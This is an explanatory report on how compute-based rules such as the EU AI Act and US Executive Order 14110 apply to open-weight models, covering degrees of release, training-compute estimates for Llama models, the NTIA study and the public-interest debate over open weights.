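# Open-weight and semi-open AI models under compute-based regulation: Llama 3 and after

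## Open and semi-open releases, training compute and thresholds

Compute-based regulation applies extra rules to AI models whose training used more than a set amount of computation. The United States set such a threshold in an executive order of October 2023, and the European Union set one in its AI Act of 2024. These thresholds also apply to open-weight models, whose weights the public can download. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model and alter it. Meta made the best-known open-weight family, Llama, and its largest Llama 3 model crossed the European threshold in July 2024.

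Open weights complicate compute-based rules because many safety duties depend on the developer still controlling the model after launch. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse and switch the model off, but it can do neither for copies of published weights that other people hold. How much this matters depends on what the developer has released and to whom.

### Degrees of release

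The labels "open" and "closed" leave out most of the choices that developers make about release, and *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) calls the division a false dichotomy. Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) introduced the scale that later papers cite, with six levels ranging from a system that nobody outside the developer can use to one whose every component is public. Solaiman sorts releases mainly by what people can access. Legal rules also depend on the licence, so the five arrangements below divide the scale a little differently.

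The most controlled of the five is access through the developer's service, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. Users send text to the developer's servers and get an answer back, but the developer keeps the weights.

A developer can instead give the weights only to approved researchers, as Meta did with its first LLaMA models in February 2023. *LLaMA* (2023) states that the models were being released to the research community, and the survey *ChatGPT Alternative Solutions* (2024) reports that the licence ruled out commercial use.

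Releases to approved researchers and releases under a restrictive licence are both semi-open. Under a restrictive licence, anyone can download the weights, but the terms limit who may use them or for what. Sources disagree on how to classify BLOOM, a language model that the volunteer research community BigScience built in 2022. Solaiman counts it as fully open because BigScience published all the components. The research organisation Epoch AI, which keeps a database of AI models, lists it as open weights with restricted use in *Training tokens per parameter*. Llama 2 also has a restrictive licence. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, announced it for research and commercial use, but under Meta's own licence, which sets conditions.

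Under the EU AI Act, a free and open-source licence lets anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model without payment. The French company Mistral AI released Mistral 7B under one such licence, Apache 2.0, in September 2023, but did not release the training data. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025), a licence does not qualify if it restricts use to research, bans redistribution or caps the number of users, but it may require users to credit the developer.

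A full release also includes the training data and the code. EleutherAI, a decentralised research collective, published its GPT-J model together with the Pile, the dataset used to train it. Outsiders could then examine the training data and, with enough hardware, try to train the model again.

Only the first of these arrangements lets the developer change or withdraw access after release. A company that runs a model as a service can limit how much each customer sends, block an account, or fix a fault for everyone at once. Policy writers call the deliberate use of such powers structured access, which *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) sums up as the ability to enforce use policies, monitor, and revoke. Once someone has downloaded a model's weights, however, they can run them on their own machine without a connection to the developer and copy them for others. If the developer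 deletes the original file from its website, new downloads from that site stop, but existing copies still work. The licence may give the developer a legal claim against a user who breaks it, provided the developer can find that user. Solaiman adds that people who hold the weights can more easily weaken or disable safety controls such as content filters.

Restricting the download to approved people offers limited protection, because any one of them can pass the file on. Solaiman calls such gating unreliable as a technical mechanism but still worth having as a barrier. In 2022 Stability AI planned to release its image generator Stable Diffusion in stages, with access through its own servers first and the weights later, but the weights leaked after 12 days. Hardware also limits use, since ordinary home computers cannot run the largest models, but it does not stop a company or a government.

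An official check on an open-weight model is useful before the model is published. In 2019, OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months while it studied the possible harms. It could have stopped at any stage, but it could not have taken back the sizes it had already released. A regulator who wants the same chance to intervene needs a way to identify the models worth checking before their release, and lawmakers chose training compute for this purpose.

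### How to count training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single calculation such as an addition or multiplication. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, warn against confusing this total with a chip's speed, which is measured in operations per second. Their example is Nvidia's A100, an AI chip that can perform up to 312 trillion operations per second. At that speed, it performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week.

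In an ordinary "dense" language model, every parameter (each of the learned numbers) takes part in processing every piece of text. For such models a short formula gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, the words and word fragments into which developers split the training text. The factor of six comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). To process a token, the model performs one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. Training also requires a backward pass, which calculates how each parameter should change to reduce the error. This takes about twice as many operations, bringing the total to about six per parameter for each token.

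Kaplan and colleagues' compute formula leaves out the work of relating the tokens in a passage to one another. The ratio of that work to the rest is the passage's length in tokens divided by twelve times the model's width, which is how many numbers the model uses to represent each token. The omission hardly matters for short passages, but it makes the formula's estimate too low for very long ones.

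Llama 2 70B makes a convenient example, because Touvron and colleagues published both inputs: 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens.

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP

Touvron and colleagues also report 1,720,320 hours of A100 time for the model, which provides a check on this figure. At top speed, those hours would come to 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP. Real training runs fall well short of top speed because chips spend time waiting for memory and for each other. Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives 30–50% of top speed as typical for large runs, which would put the total between 5.8 × 10^23 and 9.7 × 10^23 FLOP. The formula's answer falls inside that range, at about 43% of top speed.

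For mixture-of-experts models, Epoch AI counts only the active parameters, which are those the model uses for each token. Much of the network in these models is divided into parts called experts, and the model uses only a few of them at a time. If a model has 600 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active, and is trained on 10 trillion tokens, the correct figure is 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP. Putting all 600 billion parameters into the formula would give 3.6 × 10^25, fifteen times as much, and wrongly place the model above the European threshold.

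Because the formula multiplies parameters by training tokens, a larger model can use less training compute than a smaller one. An annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) works through several real models without naming them. One has 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, using 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Another has only 600 million parameters but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, using 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP.

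People disagree about which computation to include in the total. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the main training run on a large body of text. Fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts the model afterwards, usually adds around 1%, and many different firms may repeat it on the same model, so they see little point in measuring it again each time. They concede that changes made after pre-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in compute. For its systemic-risk threshold, the European Commission asks developers to include, as a general rule, all computation that contributed to the model's abilities. If a developer generates 100 private training examples with a model and keeps the best 10, the computation behind all 100 counts. The Commission excludes safety testing and failed experiments. It also excludes the compute used to train the stronger model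 in distillation, where a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. This omission could become large as distillation spreads.

The Commission accepts training compute estimates within a 30% margin of error, but outside estimates are often much less precise. Epoch AI's "confident" estimates may be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, and its "speculative" ones, including the one for OpenAI's GPT-4, by a factor of about 31. Anyone can recalculate the training compute for Llama 2 because Meta published the necessary figures. When a developer keeps those figures secret, a regulator deciding whether a model close to the threshold has crossed it depends on the developer's own account.

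### What a threshold does

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a law presumes that a model needs extra scrutiny. Heim and Koessler, in a paper written at the Centre for the Governance of AI, give the fullest defence of the idea, and much of their argument concerns timing. Developers calculate how many floating-point operations (FLOP) a training run will need before they start it, so a regulator can ask for the figure in advance. The company that rents out the chips can confirm it without seeing the model's design or data. The cost of training also keeps small developers below the threshold. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips costs roughly $7 million for 10^25 FLOP and $70 million for 10^26, assuming a price they admit is optimistic.

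Compute thresholds are useful only if compute is related to what a model can do. The model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, connects the two. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.05 when the developer divides the compute well between model size and training data. Ten times the compute therefore lowers the loss by about 11%. Models with lower loss tend to do better at practical tasks, and a model that is better at programming is also more useful to a criminal who writes malicious software.

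Each step in this chain is only approximate. Larger models did worse than smaller ones on some tasks, and some abilities seem to appear suddenly while the loss falls gradually. Risk also depends on how many people want to do harm and how well society can defend itself. Heim and Koessler call compute "only a very crude proxy for risk", though they recommend using it. They also argue that developers cannot easily evade a compute threshold, because less compute means a weaker model as long as training methods stay the same. But methods do improve, and the efficient open models of 2025 weaken that argument.

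Heim and Koessler conclude that a compute threshold should work as a first filter. Crossing it should lead to notification, tests and a risk assessment, and the results should determine which safeguards the model needs. The EU's Digital Services Act similarly requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union to assess their risks, even though the number of users doesn't measure harm. Heim and Koessler also considered user numbers for AI models, but these are unknown before release and remain uncertain afterwards for open-weight models, because nobody can count the copies. Tests of dangerous abilities track risk more closely than compute does, but they are harder to carry out and come later.

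The filter's mistakes are harder to correct for open weights than for a hosted model. Heim and Koessler would let a developer start with precautions and drop them once tests show that the model is safe. A company that hosts its model can also add safeguards that it first thought unnecessary, but once it releases the weights, it can add them only to its own copy. To affect the decision to release the weights, the examination has to take place after training ends and before release.

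Lawmakers have settled on three round numbers as training-compute thresholds. The table lists the main European and US federal uses of each, including the January 2025 export rule, which Kumar and Manning (2025) discuss alongside the AI Act in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*.

| Line | Legal text | Models it picks out |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | US Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) | Models trained mainly on biological sequence data |
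| 10^23 FLOP | European Commission guidelines (July 2025) | General-purpose AI models, if they can generate language, or images or video from text |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU AI Act, Article 51(2) (2024) | General-purpose models presumed to pose systemic risk |
| 10^26 FLOP | US Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) | AI models in general |
| 10^26 FLOP | US AI Diffusion Framework (January 2025) | "Controlled models" under export rules |

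The Trump administration revoked the executive order in January 2025 and announced in May that it would drop the export rule. Llama 2 70B's training compute, 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, is more than eight times the lowest threshold and about a twelfth of the AI Act's.

The European compute thresholds are presumptions, so a model's classification can differ from what its training compute suggests. A model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose even if its training took 10^24 FLOP. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer of a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP can argue that it is not among the most advanced models, and the Commission can designate a model below that threshold as one of them if its capabilities or impact match theirs.

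The number of developers a law covers depends heavily on the compute threshold it sets. Around the time of the guidelines, Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10^23 FLOP and another 126 that might be, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. In April 2025 Kumar and Manning put the number of publicly available models at about 30 above 10^25 FLOP and two above 10^26. Extrapolating from the growth in compute, they projected 103 to 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10^26. In their median forecast, a threshold that covered every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run would capture a steadier 14 to 16 models a year. The AI Act instead uses a fixed threshold, which the Commission can amend.

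## 2023 to July 2024: the first US threshold and the public-interest case for open models

Open model weights became a political question in the United States after Meta's first LLaMA models leaked in early 2023. Meta had announced four sizes in February, from 7 to 65 billion parameters. It gave the files only to approved researchers, government officials and members of civil society, according to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*. Soon afterwards a user of the message board 4chan posted the model through BitTorrent, a system for sharing files directly between users. Vice called it the first public leak of a major technology company's proprietary AI model.

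The leaked files were useful to people without large budgets. According to *LLaMA*, the 13-billion-parameter version did better than OpenAI's GPT-3 on most benchmarks, although GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and it ran on a single V100, an older Nvidia chip than the A100. The largest version came close to the best models that Google and DeepMind had described. Meta trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens, so the usual formula gives:

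6 × (65.2 × 10^9) × (1.4 × 10^12) ≈ 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP

The model that started the dispute was trained with about 180 times less compute than the general reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP that the US government later set, and 18 times less than the European threshold for systemic risk, so neither threshold would have applied to it.

### The senators' letter and the call for licences

On 6 June 2023 Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the chair and the ranking Republican of the Senate subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg (U.S. Senate, 2023). They agreed that outsiders with the full model could do research and testing that closed systems made harder, and that without open models a few established firms might dominate AI. But they complained that Meta had released LLaMA with few protections and should have expected it to spread.

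To show the danger, the senators compared how ChatGPT and LLaMA responded to a request for a note in which the writer pretends to be someone's son and asks for money. ChatGPT refused and LLaMA wrote the note. The comparison was partly unfair, because OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to refuse such requests, while LLaMA was a research model without that training. But the senators also argued that a company can update a centralised model when abuse appears, whereas a released model stays available to criminals for good. They had little evidence by then of serious harm from LLaMA itself. Their examples of its use were automated conversations on the dating app Tinder and Alpaca, a Stanford chatbot built from LLaMA that its makers took offline after it gave false answers.

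The senators asked Meta how many researchers it had approved, how it had vetted them, and whether it had considered giving access through its own servers instead. They also asked whether Meta had a policy for withholding some models from the public, for example "based on the model's parameter size". This was an early version of the idea that size could identify the models needing more care, although later rules used training compute instead of parameters.

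VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat* reported that experts saw the letter as a threat to the open-source AI community. Despite the letter, Meta reaffirmed its commitment to an "open science-based approach" and, the following month, released Llama 2 for anyone to download under its own licence, rather than only to approved applicants.

Some politicians wanted developers to get permission before working on such models at all. In May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told the same subcommittee that he agreed with calls for a new AI regulator. The day after the letter, Senator Hawley's office published *Hawley Announces Guiding Principles for Future AI Legislation*, which included a licence requirement for entities working on generative AI models. As worded, the principle has no lower limit on size, so it could have covered a student altering a downloaded model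 as well as OpenAI.

Licensing would have affected open releases more than hosted services. A company that hosts its model can hold one licence for the whole business, but many people improve and republish an open-weight model, and each of them might need a licence. Stability AI's head of public policy made this objection in a guest post for IEEE Spectrum in early 2024, writing that people working from "dorm rooms and dining tables" could not meet the licensing requirements proposed in Congress. His company publishes open models and had an interest in the outcome, but the difficulty he described would exist regardless. A high compute threshold removes most of that difficulty, because few people can afford a training run of that size.

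### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) on 30 October 2023. It created a duty to report but did not require a licence to release a model. The order directed the Secretary of Commerce to collect the reports under the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence.

Companies had to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if they had trained it mainly on biological sequence data. These figures were temporary and applied until the Secretary set other technical conditions. The reports had to cover three subjects:

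- training under way or planned, and how the company protected it from sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how the company secured them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harmful things.

Until the government's standards body issued guidance on testing, companies had to report any results they already had on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy itself. The order also required owners of computing clusters to report any with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second, which would take about 320,000 A100 chips. Running at full speed, such a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in under 12 days.

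The order did not exempt open-weight developers. A company training a model above the threshold would have had to report the training run and its test results to the government, but it could still have published the weights. The order also required companies to report who held the weights, which a company can do while it keeps them on its own servers but not after it publishes them. For open models, the rule was mainly useful before release, when officials could learn that a large model was coming and ask what the tests had found.

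The order gave no reason for choosing 10^26. Stability AI's policy head complained that the number had first appeared in a passing footnote in a research paper, and that there was no agreed method for showing whether models above it posed a serious risk that other measures could not reduce. He accepted that the thresholds spared nearly all existing models and that the first firms to cross them could afford the paperwork. He worried about later years, when smaller developers might reach the same amount of compute.

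The order addressed open weights separately, in Section 4.6, and postponed a decision on them. The section states that publishing weights can bring "substantial benefits to innovation" but also substantial security risks, such as the removal of safeguards. It gave the Commerce Department 270 days to consult the public and recommend a policy to the president.

### What the NTIA study recommended

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications and internet policy, did the study. It invited comments in February 2024, received 332 and held two public events. Commenters included Google, Intel, the code-hosting company GitHub, the model-sharing platform Hugging Face and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. NTIA published its recommendations on 30 July. The full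 study, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (NTIA, 2024), draws largely on the comments and earlier research, and NTIA ran no experiments of its own.

NTIA considered whether the government should restrict the publication of weights, monitor the models and prepare to act, or accept and even promote openness. It recommended monitoring because it found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were justified now or that they would never be justified.

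This conclusion depends on NTIA's choice to count only marginal risk, meaning the risk that a release adds beyond what people could already do. To count, a danger had to be greater with a new open model than with any of three alternatives: closed models, existing tools such as search engines, and open models already in circulation. The last comparison matters because a ban on new releases would not remove older models from circulation. NTIA concluded that no model of the time, open or closed, helped with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons more than information already on the internet did. On hacking, it called the added risk unclear and thought that fraudulent emails and similar deception might be the most significant near-term use. Researchers ran most of the direct experiments on marginal risk later.

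NTIA also expected restrictions to have drawbacks. They would make it harder for outsiders to study the models and gather evidence that regulators needed. Investment and skilled people might move abroad, and foreign developers could keep publishing weights. Some commenters argued that the First Amendment protects the publication of weights, as some courts have found for software code. A size limit could also miss existing harms, since people were already using models far smaller than those in the study to make sexual images of children and intimate images of real adults.

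The study's scope shows the same weakness. Executive Order 14110 defined a "dual-use foundation model" partly by its having at least tens of billions of parameters, and NTIA left out models with fewer than 10 billion. Yet it noted that Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, did better on several benchmarks than the older Llama 2 70B, which met the definition. Similarly, NTIA said that counts of training operations could serve as a first step in finding models that deserve scrutiny, but that any fixed number would go out of date as methods and chips improved.

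NTIA acknowledged that monitoring may reveal a model is dangerous only after its weights have spread, because researchers mostly study models that are already public. It therefore proposed watching the best closed models for early warning. It called the time between an ability appearing in closed models and in open ones the "policymaking runway", and advised the government to measure it. During that time, officials could test the closed model and decide whether to allow an open equivalent.

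This approach can work only if open models trail closed ones by long enough for the government to respond. NTIA wrote only that open models were likely to catch up within months or years. Two years later, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that leading open models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months in cyber capability, according to *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026). The NTIA study took nine months from order to publication. A government that began studying a dangerous capability only after closed models had it would probably finish too late, so it would need the tests and legal powers ready beforehand. NTIA admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor many of these risks or respond to them.

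NTIA proposed that officials keep a list of specific risks, each with its own warning signs, threshold for considering action, and possible responses. It set no single threshold for restricting weights. Restrictions on models would need "significant evidence of risk", and the marginal risks would have to substantially outweigh the benefits. An appendix illustrates the method with weapons, where the two warning signs are how much training a person would need to build one with a model's help and how easily that person could get the materials. The responses officials might consider are restricting open weights and access to certain classes of closed models, restricting the physical ingredients, and placing security controls on customers who fine-tune closed models through a developer's service.

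| Source of materials | Average person | Bachelor's degree or hobbyist | Master's degree | Doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local shop or internet | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Materials or fine-tuning |
| Specialist supplier, no legal limits | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models or materials | Materials |
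| Specialist supplier, light rules | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models or materials | Nothing |
| Specialist supplier, heavy rules | Models | Models | Nothing | Nothing |

NTIA offered the grid only as an example of how officials might decide, but it shows how far the agency had moved from the order's reporting threshold, because it does not use training compute. Under the grid, restricting models becomes an option once people without a doctorate could make the weapon, and in many cases controlling materials would be an alternative. The grid would be hard to fill in, since experts would have to judge what a hobbyist could achieve with a model before anyone had tried.

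President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, and the White House (2025) confirmed the revocation in a notice to Congress that March. The reporting threshold had lasted less than fifteen months. Its end removed a source of advance notice that NTIA's kind of monitoring could have relied on. A later order, issued in June 2026, selects frontier models by their cyber capability (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*).

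### The case for open release

Supporters say open weights benefit the public in research, safety, competition, cost, privacy and national independence. The evidence is stronger for some of these claims than for others, and some of the benefits require more than access to the weights.

Researchers can learn more from a model's weights than from a hosted chatbot, which usually gives them only the text it returns. With the weights, they can examine the calculations inside the model, change parts of it and measure the effect. NTIA lists interpretability, the study of how a model produces its answers, among the subjects that open weights help academics investigate, along with bias, watermarking and the memorisation of training text. A downloaded file also stays the same, so another team can repeat an experiment on exactly the same model, whereas the company behind a hosted model may change or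 withdraw it.

Universities rely on other people's weights because training a large model takes so much computing. Meta used 2,048 A100 chips for about 21 days to train the largest LLaMA. A laboratory with eight such chips working at the same speed would need almost fifteen years. The same laboratory could download the 13-billion-parameter model and run it on one chip. Alpaca, which the senators presented as a warning, also shows the benefit, because a university team made a working chatbot from LLaMA and found its faults without paying to train a large model from scratch.

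Weights alone do not give academics equal footing with companies, and NTIA cautioned that the gain for research may be limited because researchers also need chips and training data. Executive Order 14110 required a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, a shared pool of computing power, data and models for researchers. NTIA supported the programme as a way to subsidise open work. It also said that relying on free models may give firms less reason to pay for expensive research of their own.

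Open weights also allow outside scrutiny, which gives the public a reason to care about research access. More people can look for faults in an open model, and a hospital or public authority can test it before relying on it. The same access also helps attackers. NTIA noted that closed models share properties with open ones, so an attack developed on an open model may also work on a company's hosted model. Publishing weights helps defenders find weaknesses early, but this is useful only if someone fixes them, and a fix to an open model reaches only the users who replace their old copy.

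NTIA described similar gains in cyber defence. Security firms can adapt an open model to detect attacks without sending sensitive records to another company. SecurityBERT, a privacy-preserving tool for detecting threats, is one such model. NTIA left open whether defenders gain more than attackers overall. It added that many developers do their most effective defensive work internally, so less of the benefit comes from openness.

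NTIA thought open weights would bring more companies into the market for applications, because a small firm can build a product without first training a model and can switch suppliers more easily if several good models are available. It did not expect the same among developers of leading models, since training one still takes vast resources. Developers of open models also learn less from users, because they generally do not see how people use the copies, while a company with a popular hosted service can learn from its customers' conversations.

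By 2026 open models were good enough to be real alternatives for many buyers. An article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes restrictions on open models, cites a January 2026 study in which they reached more than 90% of closed models' capabilities. Such a percentage depends heavily on the tests chosen, and the last few points can matter most on hard tasks. The AI Security Institute's estimate that open models lag by four to seven months is easier to interpret, but it covers only cyber capability. Neither finding shows that open release is a good business, and Hedlin reports that some open-weight developers struggle to raise capital because investors doubt the returns on a model that anyone can have for free.

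Competition may also reduce the risk of many organisations using the same model. If banks or employers all rely on one system, the same mistake can lead all of them to reject the same person. NTIA called this "algorithmic monoculture" and hoped that more open models would bring more variety. But it recognised that a very popular open model could cause the same problem by passing its faults on to thousands of products.

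Hedlin and the Cato Institute both say that open models are often cheaper. Some of the saving can come from model size. LLaMA's 13-billion-parameter version has about a thirteenth of GPT-3's parameters, so it needs roughly a thirteenth of the operations for text of the same length. Meta trained a smaller model on more text than was usual at the time, which a closed developer could also do. Openness itself lets users run the model without paying its maker for each use. But they must still buy or rent chips and pay for them while they are idle, so a firm with only occasional requests may spend less on a hosted service that shares its chips among many customers.

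Supporters can also overstate the cost of building a model from scratch. Stability AI's policy head wrote that open models save small businesses from "spending tens of millions of dollars". This is plausible for a leading model, but at Heim and Koessler's optimistic price for renting chips, the final training run for the largest LLaMA would cost about $400,000. Staff, data and failed experiments would add a good deal more. He also put the value of open-source software at up to $8.8 trillion, but that figure covers software in general, so lawmakers cannot use it to estimate how much a rule on AI weights would cost.

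Open models can protect privacy because users can run them on their own computers. If a hospital does this, its patients' records do not have to leave the building, and the developer never receives them. NTIA gave health care and finance as examples of fields where this matters. A hospital that runs the model on a cloud company's servers still has to trust that company with the data, although it can choose which one. Running a model locally also hides a criminal's requests from the developer, so a rule that required developers to monitor every use would take away the privacy that protects the hospital's patients.

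National independence became a more prominent argument for open models as governments began to treat AI as infrastructure. If a country's own institutions hold a model's weights, a foreign company cannot cut off their access to it, as it could with a hosted model. Local developers can also adapt an open model to a language or community that a large company considers too small to serve. By early 2024 Singapore was funding a $52 million open-source project for South-East Asia, and the United Arab Emirates was paying for some of the largest open models then available.

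Few countries can produce such models themselves. Hedlin cites a count of significant AI models developed in 2025: 59 from the United States, 35 from China and one each from France and Britain. For most governments, then, independence means being able to keep and alter a model made elsewhere. They would still rely on foreign developers for the next version, and on foreign chips. The United States hosts an estimated 75% of the world's computing capacity, according to the same article.

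The argument has also changed since 2023, when the worry for other countries was dependence on American companies. Hedlin writes that by September 2026 most of the capable open-weight models were Chinese, including Kimi K3, GLM 5.3 and Qwen3.8. He concludes that an American ban would leave the rest of the world using Chinese models, and that the United States should develop safer open models of its own. His article is advocacy and does not establish that American releases would displace Chinese ones, but it does support NTIA's narrower point from 2024 that a restriction in one country cannot keep similar weights from appearing in another.

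### What a threshold costs universities

The 2023 order placed almost no direct burden on academic research. Section 4.2 required "companies" to report models. The duty to report computing clusters also covered individuals and other organisations, but it applied only to clusters equivalent to at least 320,000 A100 chips, more than any university laboratory needs. Academic models were also far too small to reach the general reporting threshold.

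OLMo 2 32B, released in March 2025, is a useful test because it was among the largest fully open models of its time. The Allen Institute for AI, a research non-profit in Seattle, published the model's training data and code along with its weights. The institute trained the 32-billion-parameter model on about 6 trillion tokens.

6 × (32 × 10^9) × (6 × 10^12) ≈ 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP

The result is about one-ninth of the European threshold for systemic risk and less than one-eightieth of the American reporting threshold. At Heim and Koessler's price, that much computation would cost roughly $800,000, which is already more than most university departments can afford. An institute could repeat the run eight times and still have used less than 10^25 FLOP in total. The model still exceeds the European Commission's 10^23 FLOP threshold for general-purpose models, whose providers have lighter duties than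 those of systemic-risk models.

Biology was a partial exception, because the order's compute threshold for biological models was a thousandth of the general one. A biological model trained with as much compute as the largest LLaMA would have used five times the threshold amount. A non-profit or university working with a company on such a model might have had to deal with the reporting rule. NTIA pointed out that some biological design tools had only hundreds of millions of parameters, so even this lower threshold could miss tools that might matter.

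The position of academics who modify large open models was less certain. Section 4.2 does not say whether the compute used to train the original model counts towards a fine-tuned version. If it does, a student who fine-tuned a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP would own a model above the threshold, and thousands of people could do the same with very little training of their own. Stability AI's policy head had this group in mind when he argued that individuals who publish improved models should not have the same duties as OpenAI or Meta.

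The larger risk to universities is indirect. If a rule led big developers to stop publishing weights, academics would lose models that they could not afford to replace. The loss would be gradual, because weights already published would remain available. Researchers would keep studying older models while companies moved to newer ones, and it would become less clear whether the research findings still applied.

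By July 2024 there was little sign of this happening. The executive order did not prohibit publication, and Meta released its largest Llama 3 model that month even though it was above the European threshold. But the European duties for such models only began to apply in August 2025, so the release is weak evidence of how developers behave under them. The academic objection to compute thresholds therefore depends on a prediction about large companies. It is strongest against a rule that makes publication impossible or exposes the developer to unlimited liability for what others do, and much weaker against a duty to report to the government.

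Companies could give approved researchers deeper access to closed models, which would replace part of what academics would lose. The senators suggested something like this when they asked Meta about access through Meta's servers, and NTIA listed structured access for researchers among the government's options. Researchers can run many tests of a model's behaviour this way. But unless a law gave the decision to someone else, the company would decide who may study its product and for how long. This makes such access a poor substitute for open weights when the company might dislike the research.

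### Who gains from openness

The public-interest case assumes that releasing weights spreads power over AI. David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West dispute this in *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (2024). They accept that the most open systems let outsiders examine, reuse and extend existing models, but object that a few companies still control the resources needed to make and run large ones, including computing power, data, the labour of preparing that data, and the software frameworks used to build models. Meta created PyTorch, one of the main frameworks, and Google created TensorFlow. Outside developers who build on a company's free model and tools may improve its products and train future employees in its methods. Widder, Whittaker and West conclude that openness alone does not break up this concentration of control, and that companies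 use the language of openness to seek favourable rules.

Meta's conduct gives their argument some support. The senators noted in 2023 that the company's chief AI scientist had described open models as key to its commercial success. Meta also disclosed less about its training data as its models became easier to get. The first LLaMA paper listed the sources of the training text and the share of each, including 67% from the web archive CommonCrawl and 4.5% from two collections of books. Five months later, anyone could download the weights of Llama 2, but Touvron and colleagues described its training text only as a new mix of publicly available data. Outsiders therefore knew less about where the model's abilities and errors came from.

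Defenders of open release can reply that a closed model leaves even more power with its developer. A small company that builds on Llama may depend on Meta for the next version, but it can keep using the current one whatever Meta decides. Both positions are consistent with NTIA's expectation that open weights would widen competition among firms that use models but change much less among the firms that train the most advanced ones. Lawmakers can rely on open weights to get more applications, but they will need other measures, such as public computing power, to get more developers of leading models.

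Later events also weaken the idea that open release mainly entrenches American technology companies. If most of the capable open models of 2026 are Chinese, Meta's early lead did not give it lasting control. But control may just have moved to another small group, since several of the Chinese developers are also large or well-funded companies.

OLMo 2 addresses the criticism about data more directly, because it shows that a developer can publish the training text and still make a useful model. But computing power remains concentrated. A non-profit that spends hundreds of thousands of dollars on one training run needs a rich donor, a public grant or help from a company with chips. Supporters of openness increasingly ask governments for this money. Hedlin proposes that the US government promise developers tens of billions of dollars for open models that meet set standards of performance and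 safety.

The critics' argument is more relevant to what a developer should have to publish in return for lighter regulation than to whether it may publish weights at all. It does not require a ban on publishing weights, which would leave only the largest companies with advanced models. Llama 2 and OLMo 2 32B are both open-weight models that let a hospital keep its records on site, but only OLMo 2 also lets a researcher check an answer against its training text. An exemption that treats the two alike would reward Meta for scrutiny that its release does not allow.

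## April to July 2024: Llama 3 measured against the thresholds

On 18 April 2024, Meta published the weights of two Llama 3 models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. On 23 July it published Llama 3.1, which updated both and added a model with 405 billion parameters. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team at Meta, 2024) reported that the largest model performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4 on a variety of tasks, and gave enough detail about its training for outsiders to calculate the compute.

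### The three models' training compute

All three models are dense, so the usual formula applies to every parameter. The Llama Team trained the largest on 15.6 trillion tokens. Meta gives only "15T+" for the other two, so their results, the first two below, are slightly low.

8B: 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP

70B: 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

405B: 6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) = 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

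| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Against 10^23 | Against 10^25 | Against 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 7.2 × 10^23 | Above (7 times) | Below (7%) | Below (0.7%) |
| Llama 3 70B | 6.3 × 10^24 | Above (63 times) | Below (63%) | Below (6%) |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | Above (380 times) | Above (3.8 times) | Below (38%) |

Only the 405B model is above the European threshold for systemic risk. It would have needed 2.6 times as much compute to reach the general reporting threshold of 10^26 operations in Executive Order 14110, then in force. The order's lower threshold for biological models did not apply to Llama. California's SB 1047, then before the state legislature, also used 10^26 but covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train.

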